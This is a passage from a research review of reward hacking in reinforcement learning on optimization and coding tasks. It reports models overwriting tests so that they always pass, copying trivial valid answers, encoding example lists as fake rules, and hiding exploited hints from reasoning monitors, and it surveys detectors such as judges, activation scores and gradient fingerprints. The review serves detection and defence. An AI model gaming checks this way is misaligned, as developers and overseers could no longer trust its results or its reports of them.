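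Liu and colleagues describe a similar failure as "lazy optimization". Their initial reward was 1 for a correct kernel plus its speed-up, capped at 3. A kernel that matched the reference earned 2 and one that was 20% faster earned 2.2, so the model gained little by attempting the harder kernel. During training, the share of kernels at least as fast as the reference kept rising, while the share at least 20% faster levelled off after about 100 steps. In one example of this, the model's own kernel accounted for 0.014% of the processor's time.

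They first suspected unstable training, but correcting for instability made training smoother without raising peak performance. They then added a reward for the share of processor time spent in the model's own kernels, and discarded most samples in which that share was low. With the new reward, a kernel that is 20% faster and accounts for 86% of the processor time earns about 3.06, while the lazy kernel still earns about 2. The share of kernels at least 20% faster then rose substantially. This makes the reward a more likely cause than instability, although discarding samples also changed the training data.

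The speedup from these kernels still depends on what they are compared with. On short sequences of operations, 25.6% of the larger trained model's answers were at least 20% faster than ordinary PyTorch, but only 1.9% were that much faster than PyTorch's optimizing compiler.

### A flat reward with a stricter check

The strongest counter-evidence comes from Woo and colleagues, who trained copies of one fine-tuned model on different rewards. One reward counted only correctness and another only speed, and both required the answer to pass the strict check. The figures show the percentage of 100 single-operation tasks on which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

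| Reward | Correct | At least as fast as the reference | At least twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 54 | 28 | 12 |
| Correctness only | 70 | 35 | 12 |
| Speed only | 65 | 33 | 15 |

The flat reward did about as well as the reward for speed, and the differences are too small to mean much with 100 tasks and one run each. Counting the best of ten attempts could also hide a decline in the average kernel. Still, the results show no fall like the one from 49% to 21% in *Forge*.

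The strict check probably explains much of this, because it had already ruled out the easiest answers. Designers can ban PyTorch from a kernel because using it defeats the purpose of the task. But a copied list of cities is a valid tour, so no feasibility check can exclude it, however strict. Designers would have to set a maximum length, which would make the reward depend partly on quality.

### Optimization models that a solver runs

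A language model can also turn a description of a problem into a program that states the objective and constraints, then leave a conventional solver to find the best solution. If the reward checks only that the program runs and the solver finds a solution, the model can earn it by leaving out constraints, which makes the problem easier.

Suppose a workshop wants to make as many items as possible. It can make at most 4 tables, at most 3 chairs and at most 10 items in total, so the most it can make is 7. A program that omits the limit on tables runs without errors and gives 10. It would earn a reward that checks only whether code runs, and the solver would report that the solution is optimal.

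In *Solver-Informed RL*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) designed a reward that also compares the objective value with a known optimum. In the workshop example, this comparison would catch the missing limit on tables, because the program's answer would be 10 instead of 7. It would miss a program that omitted the limit of 10 items in total, because the answer would still be 7. That program would fail if the workshop could make more tables and chairs.

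This example of reward design shows which errors the team wanted to exclude, but it doesn't measure hacking or estimate how often a model trained on a weaker reward would drop constraints.

The known optimum can be wrong too. Chen and colleagues produced the answers for their training problems by having a language model attempt each problem in ten different roles and choosing the answer with the most agreement. The vote took into account the objective value, whether the program maximized or minimized, and the numbers of two kinds of variable. Leaving out a constraint usually changes only the first of these. If most of the attempts missed the same constraint, the wrong value would probably win the vote, and the reward would favour programs that left the constraint out.

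## Training records: when shortcuts appear

Most of the evidence so far compares a model before and after training, but we need scores from during training to tell whether reward hacking starts early. *Forge*, by Li and colleagues, includes training curves only for the quality-aware reward, and those curves compare two ways of ordering the problems.

The paper's phrase "early training stage" is also vague. Training on 15,000 problems in batches of 16 takes about 940 steps, or about 310 for each of the three stages. If the feasibility-only run followed the same schedule, "early" could mean the first few dozen steps, the easy problems that open each stage, or the whole first stage.

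When the reward checks only feasibility, the reward curve shows how often the answers are valid but not whether the tours are getting shorter or longer.

### Valid answers first, good answers later

Valid answers often become more common early in healthy training too. Li and colleagues designed their reward and easy-to-hard ordering to teach format first, then constraints, then quality. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li and colleagues expect a graded reward to produce the same order by itself.

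*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for part of this order. Suppose an answer earns a reward only if its format and its content are both right. If 20% of answers have the right format and, independently, 60% have the right content, then 12% earn the reward. Raising the share with the right format by one percentage point adds 0.6 points to the share rewarded, while raising the share with the right content by one point adds only 0.2. The paper proves that early updates mostly improve format when a model is weaker at format than at content.

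The same reasoning applies to validity and quality. Let *P* be the share of answers that are valid and *q* the average quality of the valid ones. Leaving out the format reward, the expected reward in *Forge* is

$$E[R] = Pq - 1.5(1 - P).$$

Raising *P* by one percentage point adds (*q* + 1.5)/100 to the reward, and raising *q* by one point adds *P*/100. These gains are about 0.020 and 0.003 at the untrained model's overall scores, and 0.020 and 0.009 at the trained model's. Even this quality-aware reward therefore increases about seven times as much for a point of validity as for a point of quality before training, and about twice as much after it.

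*Beyond Mode Collapse* uses a reward with no penalty for invalid answers. For the same untrained model, once about half the answers are valid, a one-point gain in quality raises this reward more than a one-point gain in validity. Under a flat reward, better quality never raises the reward. All three rewards should make valid answers more common early in training, so that increase can't show which one a model trained on.

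Several training records fit the normal order:

- In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model trained briefly on one set of maths problems improved by 13 percentage points on another set under strict marking, but by only 3 points under lenient marking. Most of the improvement came from putting answers where the marking program could find them.
- *Agent World Model* (2026) rewarded models that use software tools for formatting each action correctly. Format errors quickly became rare. Without this reward, more than 20% of actions still had errors after 50 steps, and the share of tasks completed levelled off below 40%.
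- In *Segmentation before Answering* (2026), earlier fine-tuning had already taught the format, so the format reward was high from the start. The accuracy reward then rose from about 0.35 to over 0.55.

*AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives partial credit for GPU code that merely compiles, because this provides a learning signal while working programs are rare. Baronio and colleagues also gave such credit, and got code that compiled but didn't necessarily work. Partial credit is useful as a step towards a larger reward, but when the reward checks only feasibility, there is no larger reward.

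A better sign of a shortcut is that quality stays flat or falls while validity rises. A fall is stronger evidence, since flat quality early on may mean that the model hasn't started learning that part of the task. Flat quality becomes more suspicious if it continues long after nearly all answers are valid. The comparison has to use the same problems throughout training.

### Runs that track the reward and the real result

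The closest record for an optimization task comes from Liu and colleagues' work on GPU kernels. The share of kernels that matched the reference's speed kept rising after the share that clearly beat it had levelled off. This looks like the model learning a shortcut, but the reward gave some credit for speed, and the share that clearly beat the reference did not fall.

The split is clearer in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), where models could cheat. They received a set of numbers and a target, and had to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. They could also edit the files that held the problem and the test. The training reward depended on whether the test passed, while the researchers separately checked whether the expression solved the original problem.

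Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the actual task, so models don't always exploit an exploitable reward.

The team then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Fewer than 200 of these solutions (about 1.2%) contained cheating. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at the start, but those that learned to cheat began within 100 steps. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero.

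The share of genuine solutions stopped rising before cheating took over in some runs, and fell as cheating spread in others. This pattern would support the claim in *Forge*, but here the cheating consisted of changing the problem or its test.

### Failed cheating, genuine attempts, then successful cheating

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) gives the most detailed record of when shortcuts appear. Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems. Code received a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. The models could overwrite the tests, but the prompt contained no instruction to do so.

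Training lasted 200 steps, with 16 answers to each of 16 problems per step. It went through three phases:

1. In roughly the first 10 steps, many answers replaced the tests. The replacements still checked the code, and the code usually failed them, so these answers earned little.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, but seldom succeeded.
3. After about step 25, they returned to replacing the tests, now with versions that couldn't fail. This soon became the main strategy.

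The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models. Wu and Tang call the first phase "failed hacking", but this label may be too strong. Models often write tests for their own code, and a test that the code can fail is a poor way to cheat. Wu and Tang also suggest that the genuine attempts in the second phase helped the models find a version that worked, but they don't test this.

One experiment used a set of easy and medium problems to test why the cheating came back. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems and never returned to cheating, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and did return to it.

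Another experiment limited the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update to 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 of the 256 answers in a step. With lower limits, the second phase was shorter and cheating took over sooner. This is good evidence that cheating takes over when the model learns too little from genuine success, because the limit changes how much the model learns from success without changing the problems.

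### Penalizing answers that resemble shortcuts

Wu and Tang also looked for a sign of cheating in the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding. One sentence in each pair described taking an illegitimate shortcut, and the other described doing the task properly. They used 60 pairs to compute an average difference in activations,

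$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}),$$

where *h*<sup>+</sup> and *h*<sup>−</sup> are the activations for the two sentences. An answer's shortcut score measures how far its own activations point in the direction *d*. The remaining 20 pairs served as a check, and the score ranked every one of them correctly.

The score rose during training as cheating spread. Given one cheating answer and one other answer, it would rank the cheating one higher 97% of the time. For directions representing wordiness, formality and code style, the figure was only 51% to 57%, close to guessing. Directions for deception and for awareness of being tested followed the cheating less closely.

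Their remedy, Advantage Modification, lowers an answer's reward before GRPO computes the advantages. In the more successful version, an answer whose shortcut score is above the group's average has its reward *r* changed to

$$r' = r\,(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)),$$

where *z* is the number of standard deviations above the average, σ is a function that rises from 0.5 at *z* = 0 towards 1, and α sets the strength. Other answers keep their reward.

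The table gives percentages. Cheating rates come from problems where the model could replace the tests, and the rates of correct solutions come from problems where it couldn't.

| Model | Cheating, no remedy | Cheating, Advantage Modification | Correct, no remedy | Correct, Advantage Modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9 | 24.9 | 1.2 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
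| Qwen3-4B | 79.0 | 18.1 | 11.5 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 24.5 |

The remedy greatly reduced cheating but didn't end it. When Phi-4-mini trained without access to the tests, it cheated on 2.5% of problems and solved 15.2%. Denying access to the tests therefore worked better than the remedy, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that it is generally simpler.

Raising the penalty strength α from 1 to 2 reduced Phi-4-mini's cheating from 84.0% to 24.9%. The formula may explain why. A successful cheat earns 3.5 before the penalty. If its score is one standard deviation above the average, its reward drops to about 0.94 at α = 1, still more than the 0.5 for genuine code that compiles but fails. At α = 2, it drops to about −1.6.

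Wu and Tang say they take the activations from the last token of the prompt, but they presumably used a token from the answer. Otherwise, every answer to a prompt would have the same score, and there would be nothing to compare within its group.

They also tried penalizing answers that another language model judged to be cheating, which reduced the rate to 31.6% for Phi-4-mini and 23.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. Such a penalty has to be large enough to make up for the cheats the judge misses. Suppose the judge catches 80% of cheats and the penalty cancels the 3 points for passing the tests. The average cheat still earns 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.1, more than genuine code that fails. The penalty would have to exceed 3.75 points for the average cheat to earn less. Discarding flagged answers would do less, because missed cheats would still earn 3.5 and nothing would discourage the ones that were caught.

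### The same training can go wrong at different times

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied timing on a much larger scale, with 325 training runs on programming problems. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers are hacks:

$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\},$$

where *H*<sub>t</sub> is the share of hacks at step *t*.

Repeated runs with the same settings had different onsets. For eight sets of settings, the team used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others, with an average error of 23.5%. *Forge* seems to have had only one feasibility-only run, so even a curve from that run would give only a rough estimate of the onset.

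Their simulator, SimHack, did better, with an error of 11.3%. For each problem, it tracks the chance of a correct answer, a hack or something else, and learns from smaller training runs how these chances change. The team used SimHack to reorder the problems, which delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6%.

They also found that hacking came sooner when the model gave more answers per problem or when the problems went from easy to hard. *Forge* uses the easy-to-hard order to keep training stable, which could have made the shortcut appear sooner. Wu and Tang found that easier problems prevented cheating in one model. These findings could both be true if the easy-to-hard order takes away the easy successes just as the problems become hard.

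Deng and colleagues found cases where a model that hacked more at the start took longer to reach onset. Khalifa and colleagues, however, fine-tuned copies of the same model on 2,000 solutions with different shares of cheating, and the copies that saw 10% or 20% started cheating earlier than those that saw 5%. These results are compatible because an early habit speeds up hacking when everything else is equal, but different models also vary in how often they can earn the reward properly.

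### From altered tests to copied tours

In the coding experiments, as in training on a feasibility-only reward, the shortcut earns as much reward as a genuine success. But a model that replaces the tests has to find a replacement that works, which took Wu and Tang's models about 25 steps. Six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly never learned to cheat. A model can produce a feasible tour without such a search by copying the list of cities from the prompt.

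Poor but valid answers may therefore come to dominate sooner than altered tests do. The theory also predicts this when the easiest answers are the most reliable. On some tasks, such answers appear before training. Most of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the bisection problems, for example, were already valid but mediocre. If those answers count as hacks, reward hacking on this task began at step 0, and the reward didn't cause it.

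The scarcity of genuine success may matter less for tours. Baseline models could solve Li and colleagues' easy problems, so a model that searches for a good route should earn the reward fairly often at first. If scarcity causes the shortcut, copied tours should become common only when the problems get harder, but if the ease of copying causes it, they should spread even on easy problems. Separate curves for easy, medium and hard problems could distinguish the two explanations.

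Step numbers aren't directly comparable between these projects either. Wu and Tang used a learning rate of 7 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, about 175 times the rate in *Forge*. The learning rate controls the size of each update, and Deng and colleagues found that changing it can considerably change when shortcuts appear. Step 25 in one project could correspond to a much later step in the other.

### Whether a model can unlearn the shortcut

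Wu and Tang's second phase shows that a model can drop a strategy that earns no reward. Once cheating did earn reward, it remained dominant until training ended at step 200. A copied tour earns reward from the first attempt, so a feasibility-only reward creates no similar pressure to stop copying.

Advantage Modification may be better at preventing shortcuts than at reversing them once they are established, because it compares each answer with the others in its group. If all 16 answers use the shortcut, it penalizes those with above-average shortcut scores and reinforces the rest, which also use the shortcut.

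Correcting the reward could work if the model still gives some answers that aren't cheats. After training, Khalifa and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B cheated 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most likely next token, but 85.0% of the time with random sampling. At the lower rate, about 93% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one that wasn't a cheat. If some of those answers were correct, a corrected reward could reinforce them. A model that copied the list 99% of the time would produce far fewer answers to reinforce.

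An experiment on tours could measure this directly. Researchers could save copies of the model throughout training on a feasibility-only reward and score the validity and quality of each copy's tours on the same problems. They could then train several of these copies further with a quality-aware reward. If later copies took longer to recover, or never did, the timing of the shortcut would affect recovery as well as the number of wasted training steps.

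## Detecting the shortcut

With a feasibility-only reward, the reward curve doesn't show whether valid tours are getting shorter or longer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a verifier accepts both good and bad answers, the full record of training (prompts, answers, rewards and gradients) doesn't depend on which accepted answers are bad, so no monitor can identify the bad ones from that record alone. The proof doesn't cover monitors that can judge answers independently, as anyone with the table of distances can do for tours by computing their lengths.

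Moya and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were right. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Earlier fine-tuning had already taught the model to give such answers some of the time, so the experiment shows only how training makes an existing shortcut more common.

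### Logging quality beside the reward

The test that takes the least compute is to save a copy of the model every 50 steps or so, run each copy on the same problems, and record SR, QR and QR divided by SR for each task. The heuristic solver has to run only once per problem, so 100 test tours need 100 solver runs however long training lasts.

The numbers below are invented. They describe a model that trains on tours with a feasibility-only reward, so its average reward equals its SR.

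| Step | Reward (SR) | Quality among feasible answers | QR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 150 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 250 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The reward triples while the quality of valid tours falls by more than half. QR ends slightly higher than it began, so comparing only the first and last copies would hide its peak at step 100. Li and colleagues' binary run has similar endpoints.

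A simple alarm rule would fire when, at two checkpoints in a row, SR is at least 10 points above its starting value and quality among feasible answers is at least 20% below its starting value, which here means 0.40 or lower. The run meets both conditions at steps 100 and 150, so the alarm fires at step 150. A rule that required QR to fall twice in a row would fire at step 200, and one that required QR to drop below its starting value would never fire.

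Requiring the drop to appear at two checkpoints reduces false alarms from noise. Of 100 test problems, only 30 have valid tours at the start. If the quality of individual tours has a standard deviation of 0.2, chance alone would produce a drop from 0.50 to 0.40 by step 100 in about 1 comparison in 80. A developer who tracks ten tasks at five checkpoints makes 50 comparisons, so at least one false alarm is much more likely than in a single comparison.

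Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on scores from a language model acting as a judge, and added a bonus for a known irrelevant feature, such as praise for the model's own answer. They date the onset of hacking to the first step at which the smoothed average bonus and the smoothed share of high-scoring answers with the feature both pass a threshold.

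They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and reported the most common onset step along with the full range. The range was 460 to 466 in one run but 301 to 443 in another, so a single step number for the onset can be misleading. In the invented run, quality first falls at least 10% below its starting value at step 100, and at least 40% below it at step 150.

A control run makes the log easier to interpret. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) scored every answer with an exact verifier while training a model on a weaker one, and compared that model with one trained on the exact reward. For tours, the control could train on the same problems in the same order, but with a reward that depends on tour quality. If quality falls just as much in the control, the flat reward is probably not the cause.

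### False alarms and missed ones

Quality among feasible answers can fall as the model starts to solve harder problems, even if no answer gets worse. Scores from the training batches are especially unreliable when the problems go from easy to hard, because an unchanged habit can then look like a decline. For example, choosing a single vertex has a quality of 0.10 when the solver's independent set has 10 vertices, but 0.05 when it has 20.

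The remedy is to use a fixed set of problems and compare quality problem by problem, since the model can still begin to find valid answers to hard problems in the set during training. Suppose the invented run used 100 fixed problems, and the model still gives valid answers at step 250 to the 30 it solved at the start. If the average quality of those 30 is still 0.50, the other 60 valid tours must average 0.05, and the alarm was false. If the average for the 30 has also fallen to 0.20, the model now gives worse answers to the same problems.

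On a fixed set, QR gives a later but more reliable warning than quality among feasible answers. A newly valid answer can only raise QR, so the drop from 0.24 to 0.18 means that some earlier answers got worse or stopped being valid.

Both measures, as well as the newly rewarded failure rate of Yao and colleagues, miss habits that the model had before training, such as Qwen2.5-7B's mediocre bisection answers. The baseline also needs enough valid answers from the untrained model, which gave only four on tours. Catching these cases requires a reference that doesn't depend on the untrained model.

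### Comparing answers with the trivial one

The trivial feasible answer can serve as that reference. This test and the reordering test below are untested proposals that follow from the mechanism.

A short program can write the trivial answer to each problem and compare the model's answer with it. For tours, one useful score is

$$\text{improvement} = \frac{L_{\text{list}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{list}} - L_{\text{solver}}},$$

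where *L* is the length of the copied list, the model's tour or the solver's tour. In the five-city example, the 80 km tour scores 0, the 44 km tour scores 1 and a 46 km tour scores 0.94. An average near 0 means that the model does no better than copying.

An average near 0 doesn't prove that the model copies the list, because random tours would also average about 0. Counting links can distinguish the two. In a random tour of 50 cities, only about 2 of the 50 links join cities that are next to each other in the list, while in a copied list all 50 do. Five cities are too few for this count, since even the 44 km tour shares two of its five links with the list. Other tasks need equally simple checks, such as whether a colouring uses as many colours as there are vertices.

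Developers can also submit trivial answers to the reward program before training. If the copied list earns as much as the solver's tour, the reward does not push the model toward the better answer. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes this kind of early check for verifiers in general, using fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs to expose its faults.

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an old case that such a check would have caught. GenProg, a system that evolves programs, had to sort a list. The verifier checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg returned an empty list.

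The reordering test changes the order of the cities in the prompt but keeps every distance the same. If the five cities appear as A, C, E, D, B, a model that copies the list gives the tour A–C–E–D–B–A, which is 44 km long. Copying the original order gave an 80 km tour. A model that searches well should find a tour of about 44 km with either order.

On larger problems, a developer could try several random orders and count how many links in each tour join cities that are next to each other in the list. The developer should also change the city names, because a model might put the cities in alphabetical order. The tour may vary somewhat between orders even without the shortcut, since the nearest-city rule can give a different tour when it starts from a different city. The test can't catch trivial answers that don't depend on the order, such as taking every subset in set cover, but comparing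 the model's answer directly with the trivial one would.

### Rules that only list the examples

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used renaming to catch a related shortcut. In their tasks, a model reads descriptions of several trains, each labeled as going east or west, and must write a logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". An ordinary verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right direction for every listed train, so a model can pass by writing that train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west, without finding any pattern.

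Helff and colleagues' method, isomorphic perturbation testing, renames the trains and cars, leaves their properties unchanged, and checks the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails because no train has those names any more. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one.

They tested each model on 1,000 tasks in four difficulty tiers. The table shows results for some of the models. The last column gives the share of the 250 hardest tasks that each model solved with a rule that still worked after renaming.

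| Model | Shortcuts | Hardest tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts are specific to reasoning models trained with RLVR. The eight models they class as trained without RLVR produced no shortcuts, even though most of them failed nearly all the hardest tasks, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the shortcuts.

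But the pattern is less regular than the conclusion suggests. Two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also produced no shortcuts, and GPT-5 nano produced nearly three quarters of the total. Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Comparing the two 32B OLMo models is more informative, because OLMo-3.1 had the same training setup as OLMo-3 but more RLVR.

Over 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the tasks. Some only listed the eastbound trains. Others looked like a general rule, but the condition was a long list of named cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged models to hide the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the task requires a rule, so the models wrote their list as one.

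They also trained two copies of a 7B OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with each verifier. With the ordinary verifier, the scores from the two checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

This is strong evidence that the reward caused the shortcut, although each verifier had only one run. It also shows that a shortcut can appear as late as halfway through training.

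The same check would need changes to work on a tour. A good tour and a copied one both name particular cities, so new names would make both unreadable. If the program translated the names, both would remain valid. The developer therefore has to have the model solve the reordered problem from scratch, then look at the tour's length and order as well as whether it passes.

### Judges that look for cheating

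Most other detectors come from coding, where cheating usually means tricking the tests. Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, along with test files that the agents could read and edit. They tried several ways to detect cheating:

- **Held-out tests.** The agents couldn't see some of the tests. Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven of them were hacks, three were heuristics that didn't solve the general problem, and four were honest mistakes.
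- **Edit detection.** A program flagged changes to the test files. It found one agent deleting files after its code had passed, and one edit alongside a solution that was correct anyway.
- **Model judges.** A language model read the problem and the final code. GPT-5 found 10 of the 12 hacks that human reviewers had confirmed among 308 submissions, and wrongly flagged three others.

The human reviewers read only submissions flagged by another method and some spot checks, so the judges may have missed more hacks than these figures show.

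Held-out tests and edit detection cannot catch a copied tour, because the tour passes every feasibility test, hidden or visible, and the model has not edited any files. Gabor and colleagues had the judge label heuristics separately from hacks, and these heuristics are more like a copied tour. In one, Claude Code solved the smallest cases by brute force and printed 0 for all the rest. Three of its heuristics passed even the hidden tests. A judge for tours would need a similar category for lazy answers.

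*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) gives judges a harder test, with 517 long coding conversations, 268 of which contain a hack of one or more of 54 types. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations and human engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it read one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare several. F1 combines how many of the hacks a judge finds with how often it is right when it reports one.

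The judges' mistakes matter more here than their scores. They often dismissed degenerate solutions as poor engineering, even when Deshpande and colleagues gave them more specific instructions. They also tended to excuse an agent that admitted its code was inefficient. A model that writes "I will visit the cities in the order given" is just as open about its method, so a judge looking for deception might well let it pass.

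Comparing early and late answers is still useful. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for differences between them. It found the onset of hacking in all six test runs, with a total error of 120 steps, 82 of which came from one run. Monitors that read each answer's reasoning separately missed hacking in three of the six. For tours, a judge could compare early and late answers to the same problem, but when a program can measure the tours, the judge adds little beyond describing what the model is doing.

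### Measuring how much reasoning an answer needs

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) assume that a shortcut takes less effort than the real task. Their test cuts off the model's written reasoning at various points, makes the model answer immediately, and plots the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept. If the reward is already high with little reasoning, the area under the curve is large and the model probably didn't need the rest. They classify an answer as a hack if its area is above the untrained model's average.

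In one experiment, the prompts for maths problems contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The trained model wrote plausible reasoning that never mentioned the problem number. The test detected this shortcut with an F1 of nearly 100%, compared with about 70% for a large model that read the reasoning. On coding problems, the figures were about 60% and under 10%. Neither the length of the reasoning nor the distance from the original model helped with detection, because both changed similarly in models that used the shortcut and models that didn't.

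Copying a list takes almost no reasoning, so the method might detect it in tours, but not if every valid tour gets the same reward. Suppose one model copies the list and another starts from the list, then shortens the tour. Both can give a valid tour at any cutoff, so both get the same high score. Plotting tour quality instead of reward would separate them. The copier's quality might stay at 0.3 while the other model's climbs from 0.3 to 0.8.

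The method also works only if the model writes out reasoning that can be cut. One small model in the coding experiments learned to skip the reasoning entirely, so Wang, Joshi and colleagues had to exclude that model. If the untrained model already takes the shortcut, as on bisection, the threshold is too high from the start.

A newer method, from *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make each answer more likely. It compresses each result into a short list of numbers and uses these lists to sort the answers into two groups. A reader, which was a strong language model in the paper's experiments, then checks 16 answers from each group to decide which group contains the hacks.

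Gradient fingerprints had an F1 of around 80% on logic and coding problems, compared with about 60% for the test that cuts off reasoning. On maths problems, they worked from the earliest checkpoints. They became less accurate once more than 90% of the answers were hacks, because the sorting tends to produce groups of similar size. Counting links is much simpler for tours, so gradient fingerprints would be more useful on a task where nobody knows in advance what the easy answer looks like.

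Other detectors are meant to warn of hacking before it is common. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) measures a model's ability to predict what the reward will accept and where that differs from a correct answer. This score predicted when hacking would start and how severe it would become. But a model can copy a list without knowing anything about the verifier, so the score may give no warning of copying. Wu and Tang's activation-based shortcut score might also miss copying, because it is designed to detect signs of illegitimate behaviour, which copying may not produce.

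### When there is no reference solution

QR needs a solver, and some problems don't have a good one. For those problems, a developer can only compare the quality of samples with each other. The developer could keep the best answer that any copy of the model has found to each problem and use it as the reference. If the best tour so far is 50 km, an 80 km tour scores 50/80 = 0.63. When a copy finds a better tour, the developer needs to recalculate the earlier scores.

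Comparing each answer with the best sample works only if some samples are good. If every answer is a copied list, every answer matches the best one and scores 1. On bisection, many of the models that Li and colleagues tested reached only about half the solver's quality, and without the solver they would all have looked equally good. Only DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking's splits would have shown that much better answers existed.

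Even in these cases, a model's answers can be compared with the trivial answer. This can show that the model has learned nothing beyond copying, but not how much better it could do. A slow solver can also help, because monitoring needs only a small fixed set of problems. Even at an hour per problem, it could produce reference answers for 50 problems in about two days, before training starts.

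## Rewards that separate good answers from merely valid ones

A feasibility check is easy to compute because it ignores quality, so a better reward needs more information about each answer. That information can come from a solver or from the other answers in the group. A program can also repair invalid answers, so that the model no longer has to learn validity from the reward.

Suppose a model gives four answers to one tour problem, and the solver's tour is 120 km long. One answer misses a city. The other three are valid tours. One copies the list and is 400 km long (quality 0.30), one is a fair tour of 200 km (0.60), and one is a near-optimal tour of 125 km (0.96). The table shows what each answer would earn under six rewards, leaving out any credit for format.

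The "Copying's advantage" column gives the advantage of the copied list in this group of four. The "Break-even" column shows how often careful search must give a valid tour to be worth more than copying. As in the earlier example, copying is valid 99% of the time with a quality of 0.3, and search finds tours of quality 0.8.

| Reward | Misses a city | Copied list | Fair | Near-optimal | Copying's advantage | Break-even |
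|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | 99% |
| Ratio to solver, −1.5 if invalid | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.96 | +0.22 | 77% |
| Weighted sum | 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.76 | −0.07 | 61% |
| Rank within the group | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.50 | 50% |
| Ratio to solver, 0 if invalid | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.96 | −0.46 | 37% |
| Improvement on the list, −0.1 if invalid | −0.1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.98 | −0.87 | 10% |

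Jiang and colleagues designed the weighted sum, and Lin and colleagues designed the ranking. The last row is an untested variation. All the figures are toy calculations, but they show that rewards can all order the four answers sensibly yet score copying very differently.

### The cost of a failed attempt

The reward in *Forge* divides the solver's tour length by the model's and gives −1.5 for an invalid route. On average, copying earns 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.01 × 1.5 ≈ 0.28. Search that succeeds 60% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.5 = −0.12, although its tours are much better. If search succeeds with probability *p*, it earns more than copying only when

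$$0.8p - 1.5(1-p) > 0.282, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 0.775.$$

If an invalid route earns 0 instead, search earns more, 0.48 against 0.30. A larger penalty makes search less worthwhile. At −10, search would have to succeed 94% of the time to earn more, so a quality-aware reward with a very large penalty works much like a flat one.

With GRPO, the penalty is hardly needed to teach a weak model to give valid answers. If the copied list is the only valid answer in a group of four, its advantage is +1.73 whether the other three earn 0 or −1.5, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. But in groups with several valid answers, the penalty makes the differences in quality between them count for less.

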